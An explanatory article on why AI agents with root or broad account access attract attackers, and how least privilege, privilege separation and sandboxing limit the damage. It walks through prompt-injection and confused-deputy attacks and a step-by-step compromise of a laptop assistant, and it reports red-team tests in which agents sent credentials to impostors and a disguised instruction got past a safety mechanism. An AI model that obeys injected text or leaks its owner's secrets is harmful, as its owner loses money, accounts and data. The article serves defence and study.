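# AI agents with root or broad account access: why attackers want them, and how privilege separation and sandboxing limit the damage

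## Agents, permissions and compromise

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running a command, searching a mailbox or sending a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can change files, accounts and machines because their owner has given it permissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) similarly describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding deserves as much attention as the model because it holds the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions.

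A program's authority is everything it can do with the permissions, keys and sessions it holds. On most computers, that authority is divided. The mail program reads mail, the bank's website moves money, and only the administrator's account can change the system. An agent with broad access holds all of these powers, so anyone who gains control of the agent gains them too. Long before language models existed, engineers faced the problem of programs that hold more authority than their work requires, and much of the vocabulary for it dates from the 1970s.

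### One request, step by step

Suppose Alice tells her agent to pay the invoice that came by email. The agent has three tools: one searches her mailbox, one opens a message and one makes a bank payment. Following the loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the request goes like this:

1. The agent's software sends the model Alice's sentence, together with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
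2. The model returns a structured request that names the search tool and supplies an argument, for instance the word "invoice". This request is a tool call.
3. Ordinary code reads the tool call, runs the search in Alice's mailbox and collects the result.
4. The software sends the model the whole exchange so far, including the result.
5. The model returns a second tool call, to open the message. Once the text of the invoice has come back, it returns a third, with the payee, the account number and the amount, and the software submits the payment to the bank.
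6. The loop ends when the model returns a plain answer, such as a note that the payment has gone out.

Anthropic says that "the model never runs anything on its own". In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, too, code on the application's side does the work. Where that code runs varies. Anthropic's servers execute web searches, for example, but for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and file editing, the company publishes only the format of the call, and the developer's software carries it out.

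The model has no permissions of its own, so its output can do exactly what the software executing it can do. The bank receives a well-formed request from a program with valid credentials, and nothing in the request shows where the account number came from. In this case it came from a stranger's document, which the model received through the same channel as Alice's instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this shared channel by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

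### How Linux decides

When a tool call runs a command on a Linux computer, the kernel, the core of the operating system, decides what the command can access. Every running program is a process with a user ID, a number that identifies the account it runs under. Every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, which set read, write and execute access separately for the owner, the group and everyone else.

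The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes the order in which permissions are checked. If the process runs under the owner's ID, the owner's three bits apply. Otherwise, if the process belongs to the file's group, the group's three bits apply. In all other cases, the last three bits apply. If Alice owns a spreadsheet that she can read and change, that the accounting group can read, and that nobody else can open, then a process under her ID can edit it, a colleague's process in accounting can only read it, and the web server's process gets an error. A process also needs permission to pass through each directory on the way to the file.

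A new Linux process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. If Alice starts an agent from her own account, the agent therefore runs as Alice, and so by default does each command it launches. File permissions don't distinguish a command that Alice typed from one that a model proposed, but they still protect other users' private files and the system's own programs.

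Root removes that protection too, because the kernel skips its permission checks for this account (user ID 0), which can read, change or delete anything on the machine. Modern Linux can grant root's powers separately, as capabilities. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists about forty, including one that lets a program listen on low-numbered network ports and another that lets it read any file. It explains that an attacker who takes over a program with a few capabilities can do less damage than one who takes over a program running as root. However, one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the manual page suggests calling it "the new root".

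Ordinary users can run commands as root with the sudo command if the machine's policy permits it. According to the Linux manual page *sudo(8)*, a successful password entry stays valid for five minutes in the same terminal under the default policy. An agent working in that terminal can therefore run commands as root during those five minutes without anyone entering the password again.

### How online services decide

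Online services such as banks and mail providers keep their own records of who may do what, separate from Linux user IDs, and traditionally identify people by password. After a login, the service gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request so the user doesn't have to retype the password. Anyone who presents that cookie looks to the service like the logged-in user.

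Programs that act for a user need a safer form of access than the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that many services use to grant such access, describes the problems with sharing passwords with third-party applications. The application has to store the password, usually in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

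OAuth replaces the shared password with an access token, a string that lets a program use an account, often until the user or the service revokes it. Alice's agent sends her to the service's login page. She logs in and approves the request there, so the agent never sees her password, and the service issues the agent a token. Each token has a scope, the set of data and actions it covers, such as reading mail but not sending it. It can also expire. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A short expiry time therefore gives little protection against a thief who can also use the refresh token.

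Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that anyone who has them can use without further proof of identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes systems in which each object has a list of authorized users from systems in which each user holds unforgeable tickets. Linux file permissions resemble the list, and access tokens resemble the tickets. An agent on Alice's computer usually has both file permissions and tokens. If her tokens are stored unencrypted in files that her account can read, any command running as Alice can copy them.

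### The ways in and what is lost

A program is compromised once an attacker can make it act against its owner's wishes. Saltzer and Schroeder divided the possible harm into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of its use. By "unauthorized" they meant contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. That definition fits agents well. If Alice's agent pays a swindler's invoice, the payment is unauthorized because Alice did not want it, even though the token was valid, the bank's checks passed and the code worked as its programmer intended.

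The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to influence a system. NIST's *attack surface* entry, in its security glossary, puts these points on the system's boundary and counts places where an attacker could extract data as well as places to enter. For an agent, the ways in fall under four headings:

- Injected text: an outsider writes instructions into an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when the agent reads it.
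- Malicious add-ons: the owner installs an extension or connects a tool server whose code or description serves the attacker.
- Stolen tokens: a thief copies the agent's access tokens and uses the accounts directly, with no further need of the agent.
- Flaws in the agent's own software: an attacker exploits an ordinary programming error, such as a faulty login check.

Malicious add-ons are hard to rule out because harmless ones also give the agent instructions from outside. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares add-ons to the scripts that a web page loads from other sites, except that browsers have firm rules about where a script came from and what it may touch, and agents mostly lack both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that a tool server can leak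 data through hidden instructions in a tool's description. Programming errors are the least novel of the four. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* names authentication and memory-management flaws among the risks that agents share with other software.

The reach of a compromise is everything an attacker can read, change or spend after taking control of one component. Engineers often call this the blast radius, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Glossary* for its security course uses "impact surface" for nearly the same idea. Usage is loose, and *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes potential damage in its definition of attack surface. Reach and attack surface are worth distinguishing because either can grow while the other stays the same.

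Suppose Alice's agent reads invoices from a single supplier and can pay at most €100 a month. If she lets it read invoices from anybody, its attack surface grows enormously, because every stranger with her address can now send it text, but the most it can pay is still €100 a month. If she instead keeps the single supplier and raises the limit to €50,000, the possible loss is five hundred times larger but the attack surface is unchanged. The higher spending limit is therefore an exception to Chu's argument that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges its attack surface, though the argument may hold for memory, tools and contact with other agents.

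An agent's reach is also harder to judge from a list of permissions than the invoice example suggests, because permitted actions can cause harm when combined, as Chu notes of agents in general. For example, an agent that can both read and send mail can forward the entire mailbox to an outsider, though neither permission alone would allow this.

### Least privilege, privilege separation and sandboxes

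The oldest rule for limiting reach is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Saltzer's 1974 version, quoted in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), covered only programs and privileged users. The rule's main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among powerful programs and leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege. It is one of eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder offered as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs a careful second look.

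Agents make the rule harder to apply because "the job" keeps changing. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can request a fixed set of permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have no access to the rest of the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it has already read text from outsiders. Permissions are also hard to set for Alice's invoice, because the narrowest one would cover one payee and one amount, and the agent learns both from the invoice itself, which may be fraudulent. In practice, people grant broad access in advance. Of the real attacks they examine, Christodorescu and colleagues count those on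 Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor as violations of least privilege.

Least privilege limits a program's total authority. Privilege separation divides that authority within the program, so that the part exposed to outsiders holds little of it and a small, separate part holds the rest. OpenSSH, the standard remote-login software, is the classic example. Alice's agent could consist of one process that reads email and a second, much shorter program that holds the bank token and accepts only a payee from an approved list and an amount below a limit. An attacker who captures the first process can still request a payment to an approved payee, but cannot send money anywhere else.

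Privilege separation is easily confused with "separation of privilege", another of the eight principles, which requires two keys to open one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. An agent that cannot make a payment until Alice confirms it on her phone follows this principle, whether or not its developers have divided its code into parts with different privileges.

A sandbox restricts the files, network and system functions a program can use, and is enforced from outside the program. Privilege separation usually depends on a restriction of this kind. If both halves of Alice's agent run under her user ID with no further restriction, separating them doesn't protect her bank token, because the half that reads email can open the file where the other half keeps it. But if Alice gives a sandboxed process the token and lets it contact the bank, the process can spend her money without escaping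 the sandbox, so how much access she grants matters even when the sandbox works.

Telling the model what it must not do is a popular substitute for a limit imposed from outside, but it is not such a limit. An instruction never to pay new suppliers depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to steer, and the model follows it only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a check correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the check.

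## What root access and account access each expose

Once an attacker controls an agent, the damage depends on what the agent can access. The table compares an ordinary Linux user account, root, and an access token for an online account such as a mailbox. Root gives the most control over the machine itself, but a thief could get much of what they would want from a personal laptop without it.

| | Ordinary account | Root | Access token |
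|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The user's documents, browser data, SSH keys and stored tokens | Every user's files, the memory of running programs, the machine's network traffic | Whatever the scope covers, from any computer |
| Change | The user's files, settings and startup programs | System programs, the kernel, firewall and security settings | Whatever the scope covers, such as sending or deleting mail |
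| Hide | Command history and files in the home directory, but not entries in the system's logs | Logs, files and running processes | Warning emails, if the scope includes deletion |
| Keep after discovery | Startup entries until someone cleans the account, and copied keys until the owner replaces them | Back doors anywhere in the system, usually until someone reinstalls it | Access until the token expires or someone revokes it |

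### What the ordinary account already holds

Alice's browser keeps its session cookies in her home directory. On Linux, it usually encrypts them with a key from the desktop's keyring, a store for secrets. The keyring normally unlocks when she logs in, and programs running as her can then get the key from it. The encryption therefore protects her cookies from someone who steals the disk, but not from a command her agent runs.

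SSH keys, the files that let Alice log in to remote servers without typing a password, are in a similar position. She can encrypt a key with a passphrase, but many people then load the key into ssh-agent, a helper program unrelated to AI, so they only have to type the passphrase once per session. While the key is loaded, any program running as Alice can log in with it, even if the program can't copy the key.

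In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) writes that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank, the file of cloud credentials and the keys in environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start). She notes that separate user accounts would form a boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under one.

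An intruder with only Alice's ordinary account can also use it to try to get root. By editing the file that configures her command line, the intruder can make the word "sudo" start a look-alike program, which records her password the next time she installs an update and then runs the real command. On a laptop whose owner uses sudo from her everyday account, withholding root from an agent may only delay an attacker.

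### What root adds

An attacker with root access can read other users' files and the stored password hashes, from which they can try to work out the passwords. They can also switch off the firewall, the audit service and access-control systems such as AppArmor and SELinux, and delete the security logs that would show when the break-in happened.

An attacker with root access can also load a kernel module, which is code that becomes part of the running kernel. A malicious module can hide its own files and processes from every listing an administrator requests. Administrators then can't trust anything the machine reports about itself, so the usual remedy is to erase the disk and reinstall from clean media. In rare cases, malware in the firmware, the code built into the hardware, survives reinstallation.

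Root access has limits. When Secure Boot is on, many Linux distributions load only signed kernel modules, even for root. Root also can't reach logs already copied to another machine, extract a key held inside a hardware token, or decrypt a file whose passphrase nobody has entered. It gives an attacker no extra access to Alice's bank or mail accounts, because those services check her cookies and tokens, which the ordinary account could already read.

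Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Authorization* (2013) makes fun of this arrangement. It shows a laptop user's account connected to Dropbox, Facebook, Gmail, PayPal and a bank, with a separate administrator account covered in spikes. According to the caption, someone who steals the laptop while its owner is logged in can read his email, take his money and impersonate him to his friends, but "at least they can't install drivers without my permission".

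*1200*, an explain xkcd wiki entry on the cartoon, accepts the point for most personal computers but not for shared servers, where one system compromise can expose many people's data. It also argues that the administrator password hinders malware that steals other passwords, and one commenter gives the example of a keylogger, which records what the user types. That argument is only partly right. Under X11, the older of the two main display systems on Linux, any program in Alice's session can record what she types in other windows without root. Wayland, the newer one, blocks this, but a program with root can still read the keyboard directly. Another commenter reports having turned off sudo's password prompt for the reason in the cartoon, which exposes the whole machine, as well as the data, to any malware running in that account.

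Denying an agent root access therefore protects the machine more than its owner. It is still worth doing because it protects other users, keeps the logs usable as evidence, and makes recovery easier. It also keeps any sandbox around the agent in place, since an agent with root can usually turn the sandbox off.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, also used the word "root" in a widely repeated warning at the SXSW conference in March 2025. Her example was an agent that books tickets to an event, enters the date in a calendar and messages friends about it. Such an agent would need the browser, a credit card, the calendar and the messaging app, and would have to work across the whole system with "something that looks like root permission", as quoted in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*.

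On a Linux laptop, the ordinary account can already reach everything on that list, so an agent wouldn't need root. The comparison fits phones better. Android gives each app its own user ID, which keeps one app out of another's files. An agent that works across all of them therefore needs more authority than a normal app has. Whittaker also expected the agent to read all this data unencrypted. End-to-end encryption, which Signal uses, protects a message between devices, but an agent has to read the decrypted message to summarize it.

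### Why email opens other accounts

Most online services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. A thief who can read Alice's mailbox first searches it for receipts and welcome messages, which show where she has accounts. The thief then requests a password reset from one of those services, opens the emailed link and sets a new password. Some services email a login link instead of using a password. Others email a verification code as a second check, which gives no extra protection against a thief who can read the mailbox.

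In an interview for Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, names email first among the things to be careful about giving an agent. He says an agent with inbox access could reset passwords for shopping and banking accounts. The danger is greater for shopping accounts, because banks usually require more than an emailed link to reset a password. An authenticator app or a hardware key also stops many of these takeovers, because the new password alone doesn't open the account.

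None of these steps requires permission to send mail, so a thief whose token can only read Alice's mailbox can still change accounts outside the token's scope. Permission to delete mail makes the theft harder to notice, since the thief can remove both the reset message and the alert that follows it. Permission to send mail lets the thief write to her colleagues from her real address.

### Why a token can outlive a password change

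OAuth gives each program its own token, so changing the password doesn't shut out any program unless the service also cancels existing tokens. When a program presents a token, the service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, and in many systems that nobody has revoked it, but it doesn't check the password.

OAuth access tokens often expire within about an hour, but refresh tokens give lasting access. Google cancels refresh tokens that cover Gmail when the user changes the password, although a token for Google Drive alone can survive. *The modern attack chain*, a Help Net Security column by a writer at the security vendor Material, is therefore too sweeping when it describes stolen OAuth tokens as surviving password resets and never expiring.

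Many services log out all other browsers after a password change, but some do so only if the user asks. Changing the account password does not affect SSH keys, so a server keeps accepting a stolen key until someone removes the matching public key from its list. An agent that runs on a company's servers may also have kept what it read. The Hindustan Times column *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, whose writer tried several consumer agents, advises users who give one up to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their mail and calendar.

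### What a bank session allows

An agent that can only read balances and transactions cannot move money. In Europe, for example, a budgeting app can hold a token limited to reading this data. A scammer who gets the data can still learn what the account holder earns, whom they pay and when a fake invoice would look normal.

A logged-in browser session allows more. Whoever controls it can download Alice's statements, look through her saved payees and, at many banks, move money between her own accounts without another check. Banks keep these sessions short, and EU rules require them to end a session after at most five minutes without activity. But an agent can keep a session open longer by continuing to click, or wait for Alice to log in again.

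Banks usually ask for fresh confirmation when a customer pays someone new. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally check two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For an online payment, the confirmation must also be specific to the amount and the payee, so a code for paying €40 to the electricity company cannot authorize a payment of €4,000 to a stranger.

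The rules let banks skip this check in some cases, including online payments of up to €30 (with a limit on how many can go through in a row), payments to anyone on a list of trusted recipients that the customer has confirmed, and transfers between the customer's own accounts at the same bank. The United States has no equivalent rule for every consumer transfer, so banks there largely decide when to ask for a code.

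The confirmation helps only if Alice receives it somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the bank emails the code, or if her phone copies its text messages to the laptop, an attacker who controls her agent may be able to read it. She can also approve a fraudulent payment if she taps "confirm" without checking the name.

### When the laptop assistant falls

Suppose Alice runs an assistant on her Linux laptop under her own user ID. She has set up sudo so that it doesn't ask for a password. The assistant holds a token with the full Gmail scope, which covers reading, sending and permanently deleting mail. It works in her browser, where she is logged in to her bank. Her home directory contains SSH keys for her own website and for a server at work, and her partner Ben has a separate account on the same laptop. An attacker who gains control of the assistant, and can run any command through it, could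 proceed as follows:

1. The attacker copies Alice's documents, browser cookies, SSH keys and the assistant's own Gmail token. All of these are readable under her user ID, so this step doesn't need sudo.
2. Using the token from another computer, the attacker searches her mail. From this point, switching off the laptop no longer helps, and the laptop's logs show nothing of what happens in the mailbox.
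3. The attacker resets the passwords of accounts that accept an emailed link, then deletes the messages that would have warned her. Accounts protected by her authenticator app mostly hold.
4. Through the browser on the laptop, the attacker reads her bank statements and moves savings into her current account. A payment to a new payee stops when the bank asks for confirmation on her phone, but a small payment or one to a trusted payee may go through.
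5. With the SSH keys, the attacker logs in to her website and, if the work server accepts connections from outside, to that as well. There the attacker has whatever authority Alice's account has on each machine, which could include root.
6. Finally, the attacker uses sudo. Ben's files are now readable, the security logs can disappear, and a kernel module can hide whatever the attacker leaves running.

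Only the last step requires root. If Alice hadn't given the assistant sudo, Ben's files would have been safe, at least until the attacker captured her password, and the logs would have helped her reconstruct what happened. But her mail, her accounts elsewhere and the work server would have been just as exposed.

Removing the Gmail token would also have protected her mailbox only partly, because the attacker could still read it through her browser if it was logged in to Gmail. But without the token, the attacker would have had to keep using the laptop or hope that a copied cookie worked on another machine.

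Reinstalling the laptop's operating system removes what the attacker left on it but leaves every copied credential valid. Alice also has to revoke the token, log out all browser sessions, remove her public keys from both servers and reset the passwords of the compromised accounts. She should do this from a clean device and start with her email, because otherwise the attacker can read the password reset links.

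### How much access people grant

Few people give an agent all the access that Alice's assistant has, but many appear to grant some of it. The most detailed figures come from *2026: The State of Consumer AI*, a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes its results. Email came first at 36%, ahead of browsers at 33% and messaging apps at 31%, while 29% of consumers had connected an agent to cloud storage and 27% to a calendar. Fewer had connected one to health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%).

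The survey covered more than 5,000 US adults, according to *Yapay zekâ artık para da kazandırıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. For the previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,031 adults in April 2025.

The 36% is probably a share of a smaller group than all adults. Rijo's *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (2026) reports on a survey of 7,675 US adults in which only 8% used agentic AI. If 36% of those users had connected their email, that would be about 3% of all adults. If the base is everyone who uses AI, about 64% of adults by Dünya's figures, the share would be about 23% of all adults.

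Surveys also differ in what they count as an agent. SEON, a fraud-prevention company, polled 2,026 US adults in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 68% said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. Behavior alone can't explain the gap between 8% and 68%, and some of SEON's respondents may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

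Survey respondents are more cautious about what they would be willing to allow. In SEON's poll, 34% would share calendar access and 15% financial information, while 32% would share nothing. The technology company Thales surveyed 14,300 consumers in several countries for its 2026 Digital Trust Index. Playtech's *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală* reports that 13% of respondents would let an AI helper read and answer their email, and 7% would let one move money between bank accounts. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reports on a survey by Ping Identity, which sells identity software, in which 42% would let an agent spend no more than $100 and 22% would allow no financial transactions.

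At work, access seems to be more common. *Barndoor.ai Finds That 50% of Knowledge Workers Are Giving Unsanctioned AI Access* (2026) reports that half of the workers surveyed had connected AI to work applications. They most often connected email and calendars, but some also connected customer data, financial systems and internal databases. Barndoor sells software to control such access, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

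In both Menlo's and SEON's figures, people are more guarded about money than about everyday applications. Menlo's report lists email among the more commonly shared applications and gives health apps and financial accounts as examples of "sensitive applications." Yet many services will give control of an account to anyone who can open a link in its owner's inbox, while a bank will often ask for a second confirmation before it sends money to a stranger.

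## How outside text turns an agent's permissions against its owner

When Alice's agent pays a swindler's invoice, it uses its own access to her bank account to act on the swindler's text. The swindler has no access to the account and doesn't need to steal a password or break into a computer. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* named this kind of failure. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

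### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's example, which he calls "a nearly true story", comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license". This let it write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records.

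One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler was supposed to write where the customer asked, and a customer might have a good reason to choose a file in another directory. A list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the license, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

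Limiting the compiler's license to its statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a harder version in which updating the billing file is part of the compiler's job. The compiler then needs permission to write to that file, so the access check also passes when an attacker names it.

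### The same failure in a mailbox

An agent that reads email fits Hardy's story closely.

| Hardy's compiler | Alice's email agent |
|---|---|
| The customer who named the billing file | A stranger who sends Alice an email |
| The file name | Instructions in the text of the email |
| The compiler | The agent |
| The home files license | The access token for Alice's mailbox |
| The operating system | The mail service |
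| The billing records | Alice's private messages |

Suppose the stranger's email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of messages to an outside address, and the agent follows them while summarizing the inbox. The agent's token passes every check at the mail service because Alice gave the agent permission to read and send mail. As with the invoice, nothing in the request shows that a stranger's text led to it, and the service's log shows Alice's agent sending mail, as it does every day.

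An attacker can do more damage through the agent than through the compiler, and can reach it more easily. Hardy's customer could choose only a file name, so the damage was limited to writing debugging output in the wrong place. The stranger writes in ordinary language and can try to make the agent use any of its tools. The customer also needed a Tymshare account, while the stranger needs only Alice's email address.

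Tymshare's first fix was a system call, a request to the operating system, that let the compiler "switch hats" and choose which of its two authorities to use. That can work for a compiler because separate pieces of its code write the statistics and the debugging output, so the programmer knows whom each piece serves. In an agent, one model produces every tool call from Alice's words mixed with other people's, so no line of code identifies which calls serve a stranger.

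Hardy preferred capabilities, by which he meant references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. They resemble the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described and differ from Linux capabilities, which are portions of root's power. A customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing records without already having it. Access tokens are also tickets, but an agent typically loses the protection Hardy wanted because it holds one broad token and uses it for every request, no matter whose text led to the request.

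### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which here means short pieces of text, not access tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, explains that everything an agent reads gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks*, 2025). He argues that models therefore cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

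Developers try to preserve the difference between the user's instructions and outside text by putting markers around the user's message and each tool result, and by training models to give instructions in tool results less weight. Neither measure guarantees that a model won't obey an instruction in an email, because the markers are part of the same sequence as the text and the training only makes the model less likely to obey.

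Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text could never become part of the command. A language model has no equivalent separation, since the text it must understand to do its job can also change what it does next.

Perfect labels would still leave difficult cases. Alice wants her agent to take the account number from a genuine invoice, and perhaps to move a meeting when her manager asks by email. In both cases, someone else's text should determine what the agent does. The agent would have to know which outside requests Alice would approve, and that depends on facts about her work that the email may not contain.

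### What an attacker needs to steal data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data from an agent's owner: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows it sends the private data to the attacker through the outside channel. This kind of theft fails if any of the three features is missing.

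An agent that can read and send mail has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. Taking away its permission to send mail may not prevent a leak, because an agent that can open web pages could request an address on the attacker's server with the stolen data written into it.

Willison's combination describes what an attacker needs to steal information. An attack that makes an agent delete a folder or pay an invoice requires only untrusted content and a tool that can do the damage, because the attacker doesn't have to get anything back. An agent that lacks part of the combination can therefore still destroy files or spend money.

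### Two tests of agents that read email

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes how the data-security company Varonis tested an agent's handling of deceptive messages. Its researchers built an email assistant on the agent platform OpenClaw and connected it to a Gmail inbox. They filled the inbox with invented but realistic business material, including cloud credentials, customer records and conversations with colleagues. They ran each scenario under two sets of written instructions, a generic set and a strict set that told the agent to verify people's identities before acting on sensitive requests. The underlying models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

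In the first scenario, the researchers posed as "Dan", the team leader, and emailed from an outside Gmail account to ask for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and SSH credentials in plain text. In the second, the agent answered a casual request for the week's customer export by sending the records of 247 business customers. The agent failed both scenarios under both sets of instructions.

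The agent did better against more familiar tricks. When a fake website offered a $100 gift card, the agent under generic instructions opened the page and filled in the form with made-up details before recognizing the fraud. Under strict instructions, it refused at once. When the researchers registered a malicious application and asked the agent to grant it access to the Google account, the agent inspected the request and stopped in both configurations. Varonis gave it only partial credit for this test because it had visited the suspicious site to investigate.

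Varonis attributes the first failure to urgency, saying the agent put the emergency ahead of checking who had written. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the request for the customer export also worked and wasn't urgent. In Dan's case, comparing the sender's address with the company directory would have exposed the impostor. Ordinary code could have made that comparison every time, but the instruction to verify identities left it to the model.

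Varonis calls these attacks "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from prompt injection because the messages contained plausible requests and no hidden commands. The distinction matters for choosing defenses because a filter that looks for hidden commands may let through a polite question from "Dan". In Hardy's terms the two are the same failure, in which an outsider without access to the credentials gets them from a program that has it. The test covered four scenarios and reports outcomes instead of rates, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

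Salt Labs, a security research group, tested the commercial agent Manus through its Gmail connection. According to TechRadar, the researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus flagged it to the owner as malicious. The researchers concluded from this response that Manus had begun to carry out the instruction before a separate safety mechanism interrupted it. They then disguised an instruction so that the mechanism missed it, and Manus ran code from the email on a server and warned the owner only afterwards.

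The researchers used harmless code and reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, and Meta has since fixed it. The test showed that a stranger's email could cause code to run on the server, but it did not show that the code could reach the owner's mailbox or other accounts. The damage from a real attack would have depended on the files, keys and network connections available to the program on that server.

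### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Much of the recent evidence comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The attacks are indirect, meaning the malicious instructions reach the agent through emails, documents or other material instead of through its user.

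Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a test with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked across many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, had a 9.2% rate within fifteen attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

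Results from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a July rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts for Opus 5, less than half the September figure for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% on the July version.

OpenAI's own tests found lower success rates against its models, though they used different attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks, which arrive through an agent's tools, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against Luna, a related model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded far less often, about 0.05% of the time against Sol.

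Later Anthropic models appear to have held or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company published. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than its larger counterparts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in tasks where the model operates a graphical screen. Fable 5.1 showed the same pattern, with an attack success rate of 4.1% within fifteen attempts on such tasks and 0.3% on coding.

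### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2.83% per attempt, a figure from research on privilege separation in agents, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.9717¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

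Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%.

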